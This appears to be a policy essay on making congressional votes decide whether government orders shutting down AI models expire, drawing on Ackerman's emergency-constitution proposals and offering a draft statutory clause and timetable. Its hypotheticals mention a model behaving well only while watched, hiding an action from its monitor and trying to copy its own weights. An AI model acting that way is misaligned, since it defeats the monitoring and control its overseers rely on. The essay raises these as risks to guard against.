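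Only three Republicans voted against a further delay, but six voted the next day to end the Canada emergency, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* (2026). The three who joined them were evidently more willing to vote against the tariffs than against their leaders' timetable.

Under an approval rule, the government may need a guaranteed vote as much as its opponents do, because hostile leaders could let an order lapse by never scheduling one. Any member should therefore be able to call for a vote once the evidence has been submitted. The law should also fix the form of the resolution and require the second house to vote on the first house's text, since both houses voted to end the Canada emergency in separate resolutions and neither became law. The text can be very short, like the House resolution printed by Congress Docket, which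 identified the emergency by its date and the number of the executive order.

Forced votes take up time and invite stunts. One vote for each order, and one for each extension, would keep this within reason.

### No veto and no further signature

An override should not depend on the consent or signature of the person whose order it ends. Even after the House vote, which Associated Press (2026) called "largely symbolic", undoing the tariffs would have required Trump's support. The Reichstag could only demand that the president revoke a decree, and South Korea's martial law formally continued for more than three hours after the Assembly's vote.

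The law should simply provide that the order "ends" at a certain hour, rather than that the secretary "shall end it". This works better for an AI shutdown than for many emergency measures, because the company can restart the system itself once it no longer faces a penalty for doing so.

Courts would still have to stop officials who kept enforcing an order after it had ended. Ackerman expects judges to reject any attempt to continue an emergency that the legislature has not reauthorised. Judges would find this much easier than deciding whether a model is safe, since they would need only the date and the record of the vote. But the right people must be able to sue. Ackerman once helped members of the House challenge a rule requiring a 60 per cent vote for tax increases, and an appeals court held that they had no standing. A law on AI orders should give the company and customers who have lost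 access the right to sue.

The drawback of automatic expiry is that it is rigid. If inspectors find something alarming an hour before the deadline, the government needs a lawful way to act on it, so the ban on reissuing an order must include an exception for new facts.

### Secret evidence and independent advice

Four days after the order against Fable 5, senators on the relevant committees did not know why the government had acted. Ackerman thinks a government that needs votes to continue an emergency will be tempted to hide whatever might lose them. He would therefore give opposition members most of the seats on the oversight committees, with "complete and immediate access to all documents". The majority would choose the chair from three candidates offered by the opposition. Before each vote, the committee would report to the whole house, in secret session if necessary.

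Ackerman counts the party that does not hold the US presidency as the opposition, even if it controls Congress. From January 2027 the Democrats would be the opposition while also holding majorities in the House and Senate. Republicans who wanted to defend a sound AI order would need the evidence too, so it seems better to brief the leaders of both parties.

Members also need the evidence explained by someone who works for neither the department that issued the order nor the company. Congress could have the head of the Government Accountability Office, its audit agency, name technical reviewers in advance. Choosing them during an emergency would take several days and let each side try to influence the selection. Few people are qualified, and many of them will have worked for the company or a competitor.

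Wider access also makes leaks more likely. The file on an AI order might contain a working jailbreak or describe a flaw in software that hospitals still use. Members and reviewers could read such material in a secure room and publish only a general summary.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman wanted each extension of an emergency to be harder to win than the last. The table applies his thresholds to a Congress with every member present.

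| Period of the emergency | Share needed to continue | Senators | Representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week or two | No vote | – | – |
| Next two or three months | Majority | 51 | 218 |
| Next two months | 60 per cent | 60 | 261 |
| Next two months | 70 per cent | 70 | 305 |
| Each later two-month period | 80 per cent | 80 | 348 |

An emergency supported by 74 senators would therefore last six or seven months and then end. Ackerman feared that a bare majority might keep renewing emergency powers until people took them for granted. Rising thresholds would also give cautious members political cover, since they could support the government after an attack and later vote against renewal. A president who knew he would soon need opposition votes might use his powers more carefully. To prevent a lapsed emergency from being reissued, Ackerman would lower the threshold for a new one by the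 same steps, from 80 per cent to 70 after two months, and so on.

South Africa already had a simple version. Its National Assembly can extend an emergency once by a majority, but each later extension needs 60 per cent. Ackerman admired the idea but saw a weakness. The African National Congress had won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999, so it could have passed every extension alone.

David Cole, a law professor who had represented people held on secret evidence, argued in *The Priority of Morality* (2004) that Ackerman trusted legislatures too much. He pointed out that Congress usually supports the president in a crisis. A 1973 law requires presidents to withdraw troops from hostilities within 90 days unless Congress approves, but Congress had acted only once to enforce it. Courts had freed eleven of Cole's clients, while Congress had shown little interest in any of them. He also objected that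 letting 21 per cent of members end an emergency assumes the threat will be short.

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (2004), Laurence Tribe of Harvard and Patrick Gudridge of the University of Miami raised other doubts. They drew on research suggesting that groups who largely agree become more extreme as they deliberate, and that doubters keep quiet, so they thought repeated votes might entrench an emergency. They also argued that terrorism calls for narrow powers that last, while Ackerman's proposal gave broad powers and was "short when it needs to be long". They added that terrorists would know from a public timetable exactly how long to wait.

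Ackerman replied that the research was mostly about juries, and that experienced politicians are harder to sway. He added that nobody thinks the two-thirds rule for overriding a veto makes overrides more likely. He answered Cole that Congress could neglect its duties under existing laws because neglect changed nothing, whereas under his plan neglect would end the emergency.

Ackerman is more convincing about neglect, and the worry about polarisation seems speculative. But Cole's objection to the 21 per cent is serious for an AI shutdown, because a company with a dangerous model would need to win over only 21 senators in the later stages, and companies lobby far better than detainees do. The point about timetables may also apply more strongly to AI than to terrorists, since a model that could tell when inspectors were watching might behave well until the deadline passed.

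It is therefore better to let a simple majority renew a shutdown order, with votes at short intervals. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal makes more sense for an order that lets the government take over a system, because the danger of abuse grows with time and the takeover can end without the system being restarted.

### What an AI system adds

Inspectors and courts need the system as it was when the order arrived. H.R. 9917, a U.S. House bill, would make the company preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of what it did, but sets no period for keeping them. Ackerman proposed a public inquiry within a year of every emergency, and a company should keep the evidence at least that long. Stored weights are also a target for theft, so the company should have to protect them as carefully as those of a running model.

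A restart can happen in stages. The methods H.R. 9917 suggests for slowing a system down would work equally well in reverse, so a company could gradually restore a model's response speed, number of users, computing power and particular capabilities. Conditions on a restart need their own end date, because without one they become a second shutdown that nobody has approved. The British proposal, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, called for regular emergency exercises, which could usefully include practising a restart.

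Ending the order should not oblige the company to restart the system. A legislature that votes to end a shutdown decides that the government may no longer impose it, but does not certify that the system is safe. The company should remain free to wait, and liable for any harm if it restarts the system. Customers may therefore still be without the service after the vote.

### What American law allows

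After *Chadha*, Congress would have to revoke an order by joint resolution, which the president can veto. An expiry date avoids the veto because the original statute ends the order unless Congress extends it, so a majority against extension in either house is enough to let it lapse.

Ackerman considered this part of his plan constitutionally safe, since Congress often puts end dates in its laws. For example, it had given some of the surveillance powers it passed after September 2001 only four years. But once Congress has approved an extension, ending it early would take a new law, which the president could veto, so Congress should approve only short extensions.

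The constitutional case for rising majorities is weaker. The original Constitution has seven rules requiring special majorities, and amendments added two more, which leaves open whether Congress can create others by statute. Ackerman argued that Congress could do so for the detention of suspects without normal court review, because the Constitution permits that only in rebellion or invasion. He contrasted this with taxation, a power Congress uses routinely. Regulating companies is much more like taxation, so his argument would hardly cover an AI shutdown.

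Senate rules also normally let 41 senators block a measure by refusing to end debate, so an order with 59 supporters could lapse. The law should limit debate on these resolutions. Each house controls its own procedure and could later set that limit aside, but neither could change the order's end date alone.

### A model clause

Subsection (c) of H.R. 9917 contains the power to issue orders and has five paragraphs. A sixth could read:

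(6) EXPIRY AND APPROVAL.

- (A) An order under paragraph (1) ends 14 calendar days after the Secretary issues it, unless a joint resolution continuing it has become law. Each resolution may continue it for up to 60 days.
- (B) Within 24 hours, the Secretary shall give the report under paragraph (4) and all the evidence, including classified evidence, to both parties' leaders in each house and to three technical reviewers. The Comptroller General shall name the reviewers in advance. They shall report to Congress by day 9.
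- (C) From day 10, any member may call up a resolution to continue the order or only the limits in (D). Each house shall vote by day 13, after at most ten hours of debate. The second house shall vote on the first house's text.
- (D) When a shutdown order ends, the company may restart the system but need not. For the next 16 days, the Secretary may limit the system to vetted users and require monitoring. The company shall keep the weights and records for one year.
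- (E) Apart from those limits, no official may use this or any other law to impose a similar restriction on facts the government knew before the order ended, unless a later statute allows it.
- (F) An order on new facts takes effect at once, and the D.C. Circuit shall decide within 72 hours whether they are new. After it rejects one such order, any further order against that system needs its permission first.
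- (G) Nobody owes a penalty for disregarding an order that has ended. The company, or a customer who has lost access, may ask the D.C. Circuit to enforce this paragraph.
- (H) If a disaster keeps Congress from meeting, the D.C. Circuit may continue an order once, for up to seven days.

Together with the deadlines already in the bill, this gives the following timetable for an order that Congress does not continue.

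| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The order takes effect, and the company preserves the weights and records |
| Hour 24 | Party leaders and reviewers have the evidence |
| Hour 48 | The company's time to petition the secretary runs out |
| Day 7 | The secretary's time to answer runs out |
| Day 9 | The reviewers report |
| Day 10 | Any member can call for a vote |
| Day 13 | Both houses have voted |
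| Day 14 | The order ends, and the company may begin a limited restart |
| Day 30 | The limits end |

The fourteen-day limit is a judgment call. It gives reviewers eight days with the evidence and matches the longest period Ackerman would allow without a vote. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so Congress would have had to vote on them under this limit.

### Five cases

Suppose first that the House rejects a shutdown on day 13. On day 15 the secretary issues another order, citing an occasion when the system hid an action from its monitor. The company shuts the system down again and goes to court. If the department had the relevant logs before day 14 but had not read them, it will argue that it did not "know" what was in them. A judge should reject this argument, because accepting it would reward agencies for not reading their files, but the wording does not quite settle the point. If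 the company wins, it has lost about three days, and the secretary cannot try again without the court's permission.

Suppose the secretary issues an order on 22 December 2028, while Congress is away, and the order will end on 5 January 2029. The old Congress leaves office on 3 January, and any resolution it has not finished lapses. The new House must elect a speaker before doing anything else, which in January 2023 took until the 7th. A president who thinks the danger is real should therefore recall the old Congress before the new year. If he does not, the order may lapse without a vote, but nobody can use the holiday to prolong it. In Britain, the same clause would need a rule keeping the old Parliament in office. Otherwise, an order could expire during an election while a genuine emergency continued, leaving no lawful way to respond.

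The third case is a threatened veto. Suppose 230 representatives and 52 senators oppose a shutdown. They are 60 votes short of overriding a veto in the House and 15 short in the Senate, so a revocation rule would leave the order in place. Under the clause, the order ends on day 14. Congress might instead pass a resolution continuing only the limits on the restart. If the president vetoes that because he wants a full shutdown, he gets neither the shutdown nor the continued limits, and the existing limits end on day 30. His veto helps him only if Congress approves a longer shutdown and then changes its mind, in which case Congress might have to wait up to 60 days.

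An executive that refuses to comply would be harder to deal with. On day 14 the secretary might insist that the order still stands and threaten the company with penalties of $20 million a day. The company could restart anyway, since the bill requires notice and a hearing before any penalty and the clause removes the grounds for one. It could also get a court ruling before restarting. The company would be in a stronger position than the Reichstag, which had to wait for Hindenburg to act. Its position would be much weaker if federal agents were in the data centre, because the court would then depend on officials to obey its ruling.

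Finally, the danger may be real and last longer than the deadline. The reviewers might find on day 9 that a system has tried to copy its own weights, and need 40 more days to understand why. If Congress believes them, it continues the order for 60 days. If one house votes against it, perhaps to embarrass the president, the company may restart on day 14 with vetted users and monitoring. Another attempt to copy the weights would be a new fact, and the secretary could act on it immediately. But monitoring might miss the attempt or detect it only after the copies were out of reach. The clause leaves this risk in place to give elected members the final decision.

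### Where the clause still fails

The clause does nothing about an order's first two weeks. A government could shut down a popular AI service ten days before an election and let the order lapse afterwards. The company could ask the D.C. Circuit to intervene, but H.R. 9917 does not require the court to decide quickly whether the original order was justified. A 72-hour deadline would help, although judges might defer to the secretary while the facts were still unclear.

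An approval rule also offers no protection if the majority supports an abuse. In March 1933 the government had the votes it needed, so parliament would have approved its decrees under such a rule. Ackerman's higher voting thresholds are meant to guard against this situation, and giving them up for shutdowns weakens that protection.

Officials can put pressure on a company without issuing an order. They might hint that it will lose contracts unless it keeps a model switched off after day 14. The company could then announce that it had decided to wait, as the clause allows, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it was being cautious or had been threatened. Requiring the secretary to tell Congress about every such request would expose some of this pressure, but probably not a threat made by telephone.

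A frightened Congress could also repeal the clause, because it is only a statute. Ackerman hoped an open attempt to repeal emergency safeguards would make members hesitate, but he admitted there could be no guarantee.

The clause would first have to become law, which takes either the president's signature or two-thirds of both houses. Ackerman thought a president might accept such limits in exchange for powers he lacked. A president has less reason to accept that bargain for AI, because the Commerce Department has already used its existing powers to take a leading model offline. A president would probably object most to paragraph (E), which stops him from using those powers to restore a lapsed order. Even with that paragraph, the department could start with an export control letter, as it did in June, and the 14-day limit would never apply. Closing that gap would require the same limit on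 any export control order that shuts down an AI system.
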